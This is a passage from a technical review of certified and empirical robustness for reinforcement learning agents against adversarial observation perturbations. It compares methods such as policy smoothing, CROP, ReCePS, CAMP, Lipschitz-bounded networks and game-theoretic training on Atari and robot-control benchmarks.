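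The true probabilities are unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimate them from 10,000 episodes and use the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Even if all 10,000 episodes succeed, p is only about 0.9997, the value in the last row of the table, and the guaranteed probability falls below one half once b exceeds about 3.4σ. Running more episodes raises this threshold only slowly, because Φ⁻¹(p) grows slowly as p approaches 1.

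In one-round Pong, which ends after a single goal, an episode took up to 0.46 seconds on one graphics card, so 10,000 episodes would take up to about 77 minutes. The designer has to run a new set of episodes for each noise level, but can use the same set for every budget.

### How strong the guarantees were

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, one-round Pong, a 250-step version of Freeway, and Mountain Car, which has continuous actions. In the Atari games, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations.

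In CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed mean return at larger budgets was higher than the return undefended agents earned under attack. The attacker saved its budget for moments when a wrong action would lose the agent a lot of value.

A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allows. Either the certificate is loose for these tasks or the attack was weak. The attacker planned its perturbations using an average over 128 noise samples, but the agent acted on a single sample that the attacker couldn't predict.

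No better formula is possible without further assumptions about the task. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a cutoff. When the attacker uses the whole budget b to perturb that coordinate, the probability of winning falls exactly to the guaranteed value.

Most tasks are less fragile than this game. In a full match of Pong, played until one player has 21 points, the certificate became uninformative. The formula must cover perturbations that ruin all later rewards, but losing one point has little effect on the next. To attack 21 rounds as strongly as one, the attacker needs √21, or about 4.6, times the budget. The agent would need 4.6 times as much noise to keep the same guarantee, and it can't play well with that much.

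### Converting between budgets

To compare these guarantees with the usual per-step budgets, suppose that an attacker can change each of d coordinates by up to ε on each of H steps. The total ℓ2 size of its perturbations can then reach

b = ε√(dH)

For Hopper, this turns a per-step ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 into a whole-episode budget of about 7.9. The last column of the table shows how much noise an agent that succeeds 90% of the time without an attack would need to guarantee a 50% chance of success under attack.

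| Task | Per-step ℓ∞ budget | Coordinates | Steps | Whole-episode ℓ2 budget | σ needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 11 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 17 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Freeway | 1/255 | 7,056 | 250 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| CartPole | 0.075 | 4 | 200 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

These noise levels are impractical. On Hopper, the noise would be about six times the normal spread of each coordinate, and on Freeway four times the difference between a black pixel and a white one. No agent could succeed 90% of the time with observations this noisy, so policy smoothing can't certify useful returns at the usual per-step budgets on these tasks.

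The conversion loses a lot in both directions. A whole-episode certificate at b = 0.2 on Hopper covers per-step attackers only up to ε = 0.0019, because 11,000 small changes add up. A per-step guarantee at ε = 0.075 covers whole-episode attackers only up to b = 0.075, because such an attacker could use the whole budget on one coordinate in one step. A certificate at b = 0.2 may therefore be much weaker than a test score at ε = 0.075, so comparing the two numbers directly would be misleading.

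### Changing the noise level

The guarantee applies to the noisy policy, which usually earns less reward than the original when there is no attack. The best noise level depends on the budget. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 90% of the time at σ = 0.4. As the budget rises from b = 0.1 to b = 0.3, the guaranteed probability of success falls from 0.91 to 0.25 at σ = 0.1, but only from 0.85 to 0.70 at σ = 0.4.

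Changing b takes only a new calculation, but changing σ changes the agent's behaviour and requires another 10,000 episodes, and possibly retraining. Kumar and colleagues add noise during both training and testing, and Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) warn in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the return drops if the two noise levels don't match. A designer can still get a valid certificate for an existing policy at a new σ, but the guaranteed return may be poor. In practice, the σ chosen for training therefore limits the budgets that the certificate can usefully cover.

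### Certificates for an attacker who acts at every step

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies Q-learning agents against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε at every step. It gives one certificate for single actions and several for returns.

For single actions, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that Q-values run from 0 to 1. No perturbation smaller than

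r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. For q₁ = 0.7, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.026. The calculation doesn't need a value of ε, because its result is the largest budget it can certify in that state. More noise increases the factor σ/2 but also blurs the difference between the two actions, so the best σ varies from task to task.

Wu and colleagues applied this to agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest certified radii at every noise level. In Pong, SA-DQN trained with bound propagation did best, and the radii rose and fell in a regular cycle during the game. More noise steadily increased the radii of the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on Freeway, but barely increased those of agents with ordinary training, noise training or plain adversarial training.

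Most methods in Pong needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03, so the radii are small by the usual standards. An ℓ∞ change of 1/255 to every pixel of an 84 by 84 image has an ℓ2 size of 0.33. Certifying a change of that size at σ = 0.03 would require the two Φ⁻¹ terms to differ by 22, but they differ by only 6.2 even when q₁ = 0.999 and q₂ = 0.001. Bound propagation works directly with the ℓ∞ ball, which is how it could certify the SA-DQN agent's actions at 1/255.

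For returns, CROP can treat the whole episode as a single function of the noise. An attacker with budget ε on each of H steps has a whole-episode budget of ε√H. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is then at least the unattacked percentile

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

With 200 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the median return under attack is at least the 8th percentile of returns without an attack.

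CROP's bound on the mean is much weaker. It subtracts about 0.8ε√H/σ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. In the same example, this is 1.13 times the full range, so the bound is useless. (For Gaussian noise, a factor of 0.4 would be enough.)

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP doesn't handle attackers who adapt during the episode. This is a fair criticism of the percentile bound's proof, because the proof treats the perturbations as a fixed sequence. But the bound still holds, because it also follows from Kumar and colleagues' theorem for adaptive attackers.

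### Searching every possible path

CROP's third return certificate starts from single actions and deals with the branching problem directly. For each state, it calculates the budget at which the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. It then builds a tree of possible episodes:

1. Start at ε = 0, where the only path is the agent's normal episode.
2. Raise ε to the next value at which some state on a known path gains another possible action.
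3. Follow the new action and every path that could result from it at this budget.
4. Record the lowest return on any path, which is the guaranteed return until ε reaches the next such value.

The search outputs a list of budgets with a guaranteed return for each, so one search covers every ε up to the point where it stops. The guarantee holds against adaptive attackers because the limits in each state cover every permitted perturbation, however the attacker chooses it.

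The method needs a deterministic environment, since otherwise the same action could lead to different states. The tree can also grow exponentially, although Wu and colleagues reduce the work by skipping unpromising branches and storing earlier results.

In Freeway, the guaranteed return for the more robust agents matched their score under PGD over a wide range of budgets, so the certificate was exact and PGD had found the worst case. In Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small σ and small ε. Part of the difference comes from the games, since an agent can score fairly well in Freeway by blindly moving forward.

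### Tighter reward certificates

ReCePS bounds the mean return without using separate thresholds. An attack changes how likely different episodes are, and the budget limits how far the new probabilities can be from the old ones. ReCePS looks for the lowest mean return possible within this limit by converting the search into a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, which a standard solver can handle using a sample of unattacked returns.

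Mu and colleagues used 1,000 episodes to solve the problem and another 10,000 to compute the final bound at 99% confidence. Once the returns were available, each new budget took 0.016 seconds on CartPole, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing. On Freeway, both methods took about 0.03 seconds.

The guaranteed returns were higher than those from policy smoothing, especially on Freeway at larger budgets. The advantage shrank as σ grew, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the wider spread of returns under heavy noise.

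The source of this advantage is unclear. If the designer knew the exact probability of every return, policy smoothing would already give the best possible bound on the mean, because a one-step game in which the reward falls steadily as the first noise value rises would match its bound at every threshold at once. ReCePS uses the same information, so a valid improvement can only come from how it handles sampling error.

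With 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence, the general version of policy smoothing can't use a p above 0.984, even if every episode succeeds. The ReCePS optimisation also depends on the lowest possible return, which a sample may not contain. If rarer and worse episodes exist, the computed bound could be too high.

ReCePS can also certify an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all absolute changes. With Gaussian noise, this adds little to policy smoothing, because every attack with an ℓ1 size of at most b also has an ℓ2 size of at most b, so the existing certificate already covers it. A third version covers a different kind of attack, in which the attacker can replace a limited number of the agent's actions.

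### Training for a better certificate

These certificates can't make up for a policy that plays badly with noise. CAMP, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2025, trains DQN agents to get better guarantees from policy smoothing. An action is harder to change when its Q-value is well above the second-best one, so the training loss penalises small gaps between the top two Q-values on noisy observations.

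Adding this penalty directly to Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP therefore trains two networks. A reference network learns ordinary Q-values from noisy observations. The main network learns to choose the same actions as the reference network, while the penalty widens the gaps between its own Q-values. Training involves no attacker and the loss doesn't include b, so the method isn't aimed at a particular budget, but it requires a fixed σ.

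Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with ordinary noise training, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate. The largest gain was on a version of CartPole in which the agent sees the last five frames. At σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. A budget of 1.0 spread over 200 steps and four coordinates covers a per-step ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.035, so the certified budgets on this task come fairly close to those used elsewhere.

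CAMP also clearly improved the guarantees in a highway-driving simulator. Its gains on Atari were smaller and appeared mainly at budgets of about 0.04 to 0.25 in Pong, 0.15 to 0.4 in Freeway and 0 to 0.3 in BankHeist, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A per-step budget of 1/255 on Freeway converts to 5.2, far above the range for that game.

The paper's evidence for why CAMP works is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest gap between the top two Q-values over 10,000 CartPole episodes was 0 for the other methods and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. A gap that small would certify almost nothing, so if wider gaps explain the improvement, they must occur in more typical states, which this measurement doesn't cover.

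Training took about twice as long as ordinary noise training in most environments. In one-round Pong, the time rose from 12.7 to 27.9 hours on an Nvidia H100. BankHeist was an exception, with times of 19.6 and 20.1 hours.

### Guarantees for cautious objectives

A high mean return can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

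U = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)]

E is the average over episodes, and a negative β makes the measure risk-averse. When β is close to 0, U is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. For example, a policy that gets a return of 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the others has a mean return of 0.9, but its U at β = −0.6 is 0.87.

The method adapts the ReCePS optimisation to this measure and assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first state. That assumption would be a serious restriction on its own, but for ℓ2 budgets, Kumar and colleagues' theorem shows that an attacker who acts throughout the episode can do no more damage in the worst case than one who uses the whole budget at the start. A designer could also compute a bound on U directly from the policy-smoothing formula, because a lower return always means a lower U.

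Li and colleagues also varied the training β separately from the certificate β. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, the certified bounds rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Risk-averse training generally gave better bounds than ordinary training, even when the certificate used the plain mean return. The pattern was similar in CartPole.

A machine-maintenance task suggests a reason. The agent observes how worn a machine is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and decides whether to repair it. An early repair costs 2, while a repair after the machine reaches its worst condition costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to make it wait too long. An agent that is too risk-averse makes many unnecessary repairs.

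The results at large budgets call for more caution, because the Lunar Lander tests used σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, 20 times the noise level. At that ratio, the policy-smoothing formula guarantees essentially nothing above the lowest possible return, even for an agent that succeeded in all of 10,000 episodes. The differences between policies at these budgets therefore probably reflect how bad their worst sampled episodes were without an attack.

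## Can a network's sensitivity be limited without choosing a budget?

Policy smoothing needs thousands of episodes, and bound propagation often gives loose limits on networks with ordinary training. Another option is to build the policy network so that its output can't change quickly anywhere. A network f has the Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of observations,

‖f(ŝ) − f(s)‖ ≤ L · ‖ŝ − s‖

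An attacker with budget ε can then change the output by at most Lε, for any ε. The neuron z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5 from the first section has L = 3 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Most ordinary networks have a finite L, although standard attention layers, the core of transformers, do not (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Computing L exactly is intractable for large networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, but *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on large image classifiers, notes that this limit can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has an ℓ2 constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

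### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the network gives each action a score and the agent takes the action with the highest one. The margin m is the gap between the top two scores. In the ℓ∞ norm, an attack can lower the best score by at most Lε and raise the second-best by at most Lε, so the choice can't change while ε is below

r = m/(2L)

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.50 and 0.42, the radius is 0.04, or just over 10/255. In the ℓ2 norm the radius is m/(√2 · L), which is larger because an attack can't move both scores by the full Lε at once. Like CROP's radius, r is the largest budget the method can certify in that state, but computing r takes only one pass through the network and no random sampling.

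A large margin m does not guarantee a large radius, because multiplying every score by 10 makes both m and L ten times as large and leaves the radius unchanged. For an agent that always takes the top-scoring action, fixing L at 1 is therefore not enough, and training must also produce wide margins.

### SortRL: copying a teacher with wide margins

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, introduced SortRL, which uses a network with an ℓ∞ constant of 1. Each neuron works as follows:

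1. It adds a learned offset to each of its inputs.
2. It takes the absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. It adds them up with the fixed weights 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on.

Offsets, absolute values and sorting can't increase the largest change in any coordinate, and the weights sum to less than 1. For example, if the values after step 2 are 0.6 and 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.525, and raising both values by 0.1 raises the output by 0.091. The design comes from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which proves that standard Lipschitz networks cannot represent some functions that a robust classifier may need.

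These networks are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Their outputs drift upwards from layer to layer, so each layer has to subtract a running average, and that average is unreliable while the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary DQN or PPO agent first, record its actions in 50,000 to 100,000 unattacked states, and then train the Lipschitz network to copy those actions.

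SortRL's training loss has one term for copying the teacher and another for widening the margin. The second term applies only where the network already matches the teacher and the margin is below a threshold, which is 2ε on control tasks and 2.2ε on video games. Here ε is the strongest attack the agent should resist, so SortRL has a training budget even though it trains without an attacker. Brau and colleagues describe the same pattern in image classification, where Lipschitz networks trained without regard to margins give valid certificates with radii close to zero.

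Without an attack, copying hardly reduced scores on Atari. The SortRL agent scored 33.9 in Freeway, 1,324 in BankHeist and 43,697 in RoadRunner, compared with 33.9, 1,326 and 43,390 for DQN. On the control tasks MountainCar and LunarLander, it did slightly worse than its PPO teacher. The next table compares SortRL under stronger attacks with the best score from any version of the BCL curriculum at each budget.

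| Game | Agent | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | Best curriculum | not reported | 33.4 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
| | SortRL | not reported | 33.1 | 30.3 | 27.2 |
| BankHeist | Best curriculum | 1,226 | 1,224 | 962 | not reported |
| | SortRL | 1,299 | 1,266 | 1,194 | not reported |
| RoadRunner | Best curriculum | 42,490 | 37,865 | 25,325 | not reported |
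| | SortRL | 39,924 | 35,297 | 32,433 | not reported |

SortRL's advantage is clearest at budgets of 15/255 and above. But the paper doesn't state which ε was used to set each agent's threshold, so the scores don't show how an agent trained for one budget performs at another.

The attacks may also have been too weak. In Jumper, SortRL scored 9.10 on the training levels at every budget from 0 to 40/255 (about 16% of the full brightness range). Either the agent needs very little information from the screen or the gradient attacks were failing. Nie and colleagues did not try SA-RL or PA-AD.

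Nie and colleagues made their Atari networks more flexible by adding two ordinary linear layers at the end, which require interval bound propagation and a new pass for each ε. They report that between 99.7% and 100% of actions were certified at 1/255, but their formula for this figure uses the simple margin rule, which is valid only if the last two layers also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

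### Plain PPO in a smoother network

In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) did not use a perturbation budget ε in training. They instead chose an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound L and built it into the network's design. They then trained the network with plain PPO, without attacks or a robustness penalty.

They compared several kinds of layer. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any input. In the earlier two-layer example, it would halve both layers and leave a combined constant of 0.25, even though the designer allowed 1. Cayley layers use matrices that preserve lengths, so less of the allowed sensitivity goes unused. Sandwich layers jointly limit the weights on either side of an activation, so a single matrix can stretch its input as long as the whole network stays within L.

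The table shows results for Pong, averaged over four training runs. The measured sensitivity is the steepest change a search found, so the true constant lies between it and L. The last two columns show the smallest attack that made the agent lose, apparently in grey levels out of 255.

| Network | L | Measured sensitivity | Score without attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
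| Ordinary | no limit | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 99 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 58 | 0.94 |
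| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43 | 0.63 |

With Sandwich layers and L = 10, the agent withstood ℓ∞ attacks more than five times as large as the ordinary network could, and lost less than a point of its unattacked score. At L = 5 it did worse on every measure, though Barbara and colleagues suspect those agents needed more training. The type of layer also mattered. At L = 100, spectral normalisation and Sandwich layers had almost the same measured sensitivity, but the Sandwich agent scored higher and withstood ℓ2 attacks twice as large.

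L matters for PPO because PPO turns scores into probabilities, whereas it didn't matter for an agent that takes the top-scoring action. With two actions, 99% confidence requires a score gap of 4.6. Switching from 99% confidence in one action to 99% in the other changes the gap by 9.2, which is possible only between observations at least 6.5/L apart. With a small L, the agent therefore can't be confident on both of two similar screens that call for different actions.

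The second task was to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, which usually requires abrupt reversals of torque. A Sandwich policy with L = 4 scored −157, close to the unconstrained policy's −153. Under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.11, the Sandwich policy kept the pendulum up with small oscillations, while the unconstrained policy could not. This attack optimised whole sequences of perturbations through the simulator, so it was a harder test than the Pong attacks. Lowering L to 3 hurt performance even without an attack.

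### A bound on the return at every ε

For a continuous policy, L can be combined with Theorem 5, which limits the loss of value by a constant times the total variation distance. Suppose the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and L measures changes in that mean in the ℓ2 norm. Under attack the mean moves by at most Lε. Two equally wide bell curves cross halfway between their means, and comparing the probability on either side of that point gives

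distance ≤ 2Φ(Lε/(2σ)) − 1

which is about 0.4Lε/σ when ε is small.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses the same small-ε form. The bound on the loss is then C · 0.4Lε/σ, which is linear in ε. The table uses L = 1, σ = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 100.

| ε | Distance, at most | Loss by Theorem 5 | Loss by a tighter argument |
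| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 158 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.060 | 1,184 | 86 |

The last column uses a tighter version of the side-by-side argument from the section on the SA-MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two runs' rewards can differ by at most 1 per step, not 2. The runs can also first disagree at step t only if they agreed at every earlier step. With these two changes, a distance of d gives a loss of at most d/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)].

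A single trained policy therefore has a bound at every budget, without new training or testing. But Theorem 5 stops being informative at about ε = 0.006, and even the tighter bound allows a loss of 86 out of 100 at Hopper's usual budget. More action noise would lower both bounds, since doubling σ roughly halves the distance. However, σ = 0.5 is already a lot of noise for motor commands that range from −1 to 1.

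### Later work on robots

Many robot policies have Lipschitz limits for reasons other than adversarial robustness. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier studies on humanoid robots used these limits mainly to stop jerky, oscillating motion.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, trained policies to copy an expert. The loss adds a penalty when the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants exceeds a chosen L, and it contains no ε. They compared these policies under attack with policies trained by ordinary copying and by SR²L, which penalises changes in action within a ball of radius ε and was trained at the same ε used in the test. Each cell gives the unattacked return and the lowest return across random noise, Robust Sarsa and a learned attacker that tries to change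 the action.

| Task | ε | L | Ordinary copying | SR²L | Lipschitz limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,182 / 873 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,418 / 1,379 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,449 / 2,430 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 10 | 483 / 186 | 440 / 177 | 473 / 207 |

The Lipschitz limit gave a higher minimum return than the other methods on all four tasks and reduced unattacked return only slightly, although the standard deviation on Walker2d was about 1,700. The certificate explains little of this improvement. On Hopper, L = 50 still allows a motor command to change by up to 1.5 at ε = 0.03, out of a full range of 2.

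Wu, Jin and colleagues also derive a bound for policies that output one exact action. Total variation distance is useless for these policies, so the bound uses the size of the change in action instead. This bound requires limits on how sharply the rewards and the next-state probabilities respond to a change of action, which a designer may not know for a real robot.

Pedley and colleagues tried to lower L in a trained network by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. They prove that pruning never raises an upper limit on L computed from the sizes of the weights. The paper's title goes further than this proof. In the earlier example of two neurons that copy the same input and cancel out, pruning one of the two connections lowers the computed limit but raises L, because the output now depends on the input. In the paper's tests, moderate pruning during training helped. Results were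 best with 30% to 50% of weights removed on Hopper and Walker2d, and 50% to 70% on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed when more than half were removed.

### Why L is still a choice about budgets

Suppose a controller should apply a torque of −1 on one side of a point and +1 on the other. A network with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least 2/L to change from one to the other, and its torque is too weak in between. This zone is at least 0.05 wide at L = 40 and at least 0.5 wide at L = 4.

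L = 40 is a sensible choice against an attacker with ε = 0.01, because the attack can change the torque by at most 0.4. Lowering L to 4 would reduce that to 0.04 but make the weak zone ten times as wide. At ε = 0.1, L = 40 gives no protection because the attacker can reverse the torque completely, and keeping the change within 0.4 requires L = 4. A designer who sets L to 0.4/ε to stay within this limit therefore also picks a budget.

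The Pong results show the same trade-off. The Sandwich agent with L = 60 had the best score without an attack, while the one with L = 10 withstood the largest attacks. Switching between them requires training a new network. Scaling down a trained network's outputs lowers L, but it also weakens every action of a continuous policy and leaves the radius of a top-scoring action unchanged.

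## Does a single number describe the attacks that matter?

A Lipschitz limit, like ε itself, treats all changes of the same size as equally dangerous. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested this on a PPO policy for Hopper by adding a constant error to one coordinate at a time. Without the error, the policy averaged 3,548 over 20 episodes. The table gives its average score for five of the 11 coordinates.

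| Coordinate | Error 0.1 | Error 0.2 | Error 0.3 | Error 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Thigh joint speed | 3,580 | 3,484 | 3,373 | 2,896 |
| Torso height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical speed | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso rotation speed | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle did not lower the score, while the same error in its rotation speed lowered it by 88%. Height was the most sensitive coordinate for errors up to 0.3 but not at 0.4, so the ranking of coordinates also changes with the size of the error. All the errors were positive, so negative errors in the angle might still lower the score.

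### A separate limit for each sensor

A vector budget gives each coordinate its own limit εᵢ, so B(s) becomes a box with sides of different lengths. Methods built for an ℓ∞ ball also apply to this box without new theory, because dividing each coordinate by its limit gives an ordinary ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1. CARRL accepts a vector budget directly.

Dividing coordinates by their standard deviations, as Zhang and colleagues did, already gives each coordinate its own budget in raw units. But a standard deviation measures how much a coordinate varies in normal operation, which may have little to do with how wrong its sensor can be. Suppose a robot's speed has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second and its height has one of 5 centimetres. At ε = 0.075, the attacker can change the speed by 0.15 metres per second and the height by just under 4 millimetres. If the speed sensor is accurate to 0.01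 metres per second and the height sensor to 1 centimetre, the budget is 15 times the sensor's ordinary error for speed but less than half the ordinary error for height.

### Sizing the set by the damage it does

Chen and colleagues instead derive the limits from the policy's sensitivity. Their method, PD-NUUS (performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set), starts from a tolerance β, the largest loss of discounted return the tester will accept. It then searches for the boxes that are largest on average over the states the policy visits, while keeping the worst loss within β.

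The exact problem is intractable because the loss depends on which states the attacked agent reaches, and those depend on the boxes. PD-NUUS uses the states that the unattacked agent visits and adds a penalty, with weight α, for perturbations that change the action probabilities a lot. Approximating the loss near each state by a quadratic function then gives a formula for each limit:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

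gᵢ measures how quickly the expected advantage changes as coordinate i moves away from its true value, and Mᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, including the α penalty. The constant κ is the same in every state and rises with β. For example, if κ = 0.5, a coordinate with g = 0.1 and M = 4 gets a limit of 0.1, while one with g = 0.3 and M = 20 gets 0.01.

A test has three steps:

1. The tester runs the policy without an attack and estimates κ.
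2. At each step of a new episode, the method computes a box around the true state.
3. An ordinary attack, such as MAD or PA-AD, picks an observation from the box to show the agent.

The policy's weights stay fixed, but the formula requires an estimate of the advantage, so Chen and colleagues trained an extra network alongside each policy to provide it. The next table shows the largest loss of discounted return that any of four attacks caused on HalfCheetah.

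| Training | Return without attack | Loss at ε = 0.05 | Loss at ε = 0.15 | Loss at β = 20 | Loss at β = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 422 | 85 | 321 | 17 | 34 |
| SA-PPO | 349 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| ATLA | 346 | 33 | 172 | 13 | 26 |
| WocaR | 331 | 7 | 31 | 20 | 44 |

The same ε led to a loss of 10 for one policy and 321 for another, whereas β roughly indicated the loss for all four. Across three robots and four tolerances, the loss stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25β in 85%. Some of the failures were large, such as SA-PPO's loss of 128 on Walker2d at β = 40.

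This control depends on choosing α well, and Chen and colleagues chose it separately for each robot and training method. For the WocaR agent on Hopper at β = 40, raising α from 0.15 to 0.2 cut the loss from 189 to 22. The bound they prove is too loose to guide this choice. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.15, the loss could exceed β by about 3.3 million times the square of the largest advantage and still be within the bound.

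Discounted return also understates late failures. At γ = 0.99, rewards after 300 steps count for less than 5% of their undiscounted value, so a fall at that point barely lowers the discounted return. On Hopper at β = 40, PA-AD reduced the SA-PPO agent's discounted return by 12% but its undiscounted score by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198.

The boxes are a poor model of an attacker because their size depends on what the policy can tolerate. A more robust policy gets larger boxes and therefore faces larger perturbations. In the same Hopper test, plain PPO scored 2,490, more than twice SA-PPO's score, although SA-PPO lost far less at every fixed ε. The boxes are more useful than the scores because they show a designer which sensors most need protection, and in which states.

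### Perturbations that build up over time

A per-step budget also allows errors that few physical processes would produce. On Hopper at ε = 0.075, an attacker can report a height that is 0.075 too high and, one step later, 0.075 too low. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit, ε̄, on how much the perturbation pₜ = ŝₜ − sₜ can change between steps:

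‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The budget ε limits the size of each perturbation, and ε̄ limits how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. ε̄ is usually set to ε/5, so when ε is 0.075, an attacker needs ten steps to swing from 0.075 to −0.075. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, it no longer restricts the attacker, who can make the same swing in one step.

Every temporally coupled attack is also a permitted standard attack, so coupling cannot make the true worst case worse. Yet a coupled attacker did well against a WocaR agent at ε̄ = 0.02 and did less damage as the limit loosened. The standard attackers must therefore have missed attacks they were allowed to make. Liang and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit makes the search easier, and that errors pushing in the same direction make it harder for a robot to keep its balance. Coupled attackers are therefore worth including in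 tests at an ordinary budget, even if nobody expects a real attacker to stay within ε̄.

Their defence, GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defence), treats training as a game between agent and attacker. ATLA's agent trains against the latest attacker and may lose its defences against earlier ones. GRAD keeps all of them:

1. It stores a set of agent policies and a set of attackers, and measures the agent's average return for every pairing.
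2. From these returns, it computes a probability for each policy and each attacker such that neither side could do better by changing its own probabilities.
3. It trains a new agent policy against attackers drawn with those probabilities, and adds it to the set.
4. It trains a new attacker against agent policies drawn in the same way, and adds it too.
5. It repeats the process until new policies and attackers bring almost no improvement.

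Liang and colleagues prove that this method reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes are finite, the list of actions is finite, and each training run finds a nearly optimal response. The proof does not cover the simulated robots because their actions are continuous.

Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD scored 45% higher on average than the strongest earlier method. The table shows a variant of these attacks in which each perturbation must stay close to the average of the previous ten.

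| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

Liang and colleagues also varied ε on Hopper and Humanoid. Every agent's score fell as ε grew, and GRAD's stayed the highest. All the attacks in these tests were coupled, so the results give little evidence about standard attacks that exceed the training budget. Some of GRAD's lead may also come from longer training, since it trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots, five times as many as the ATLA agents.

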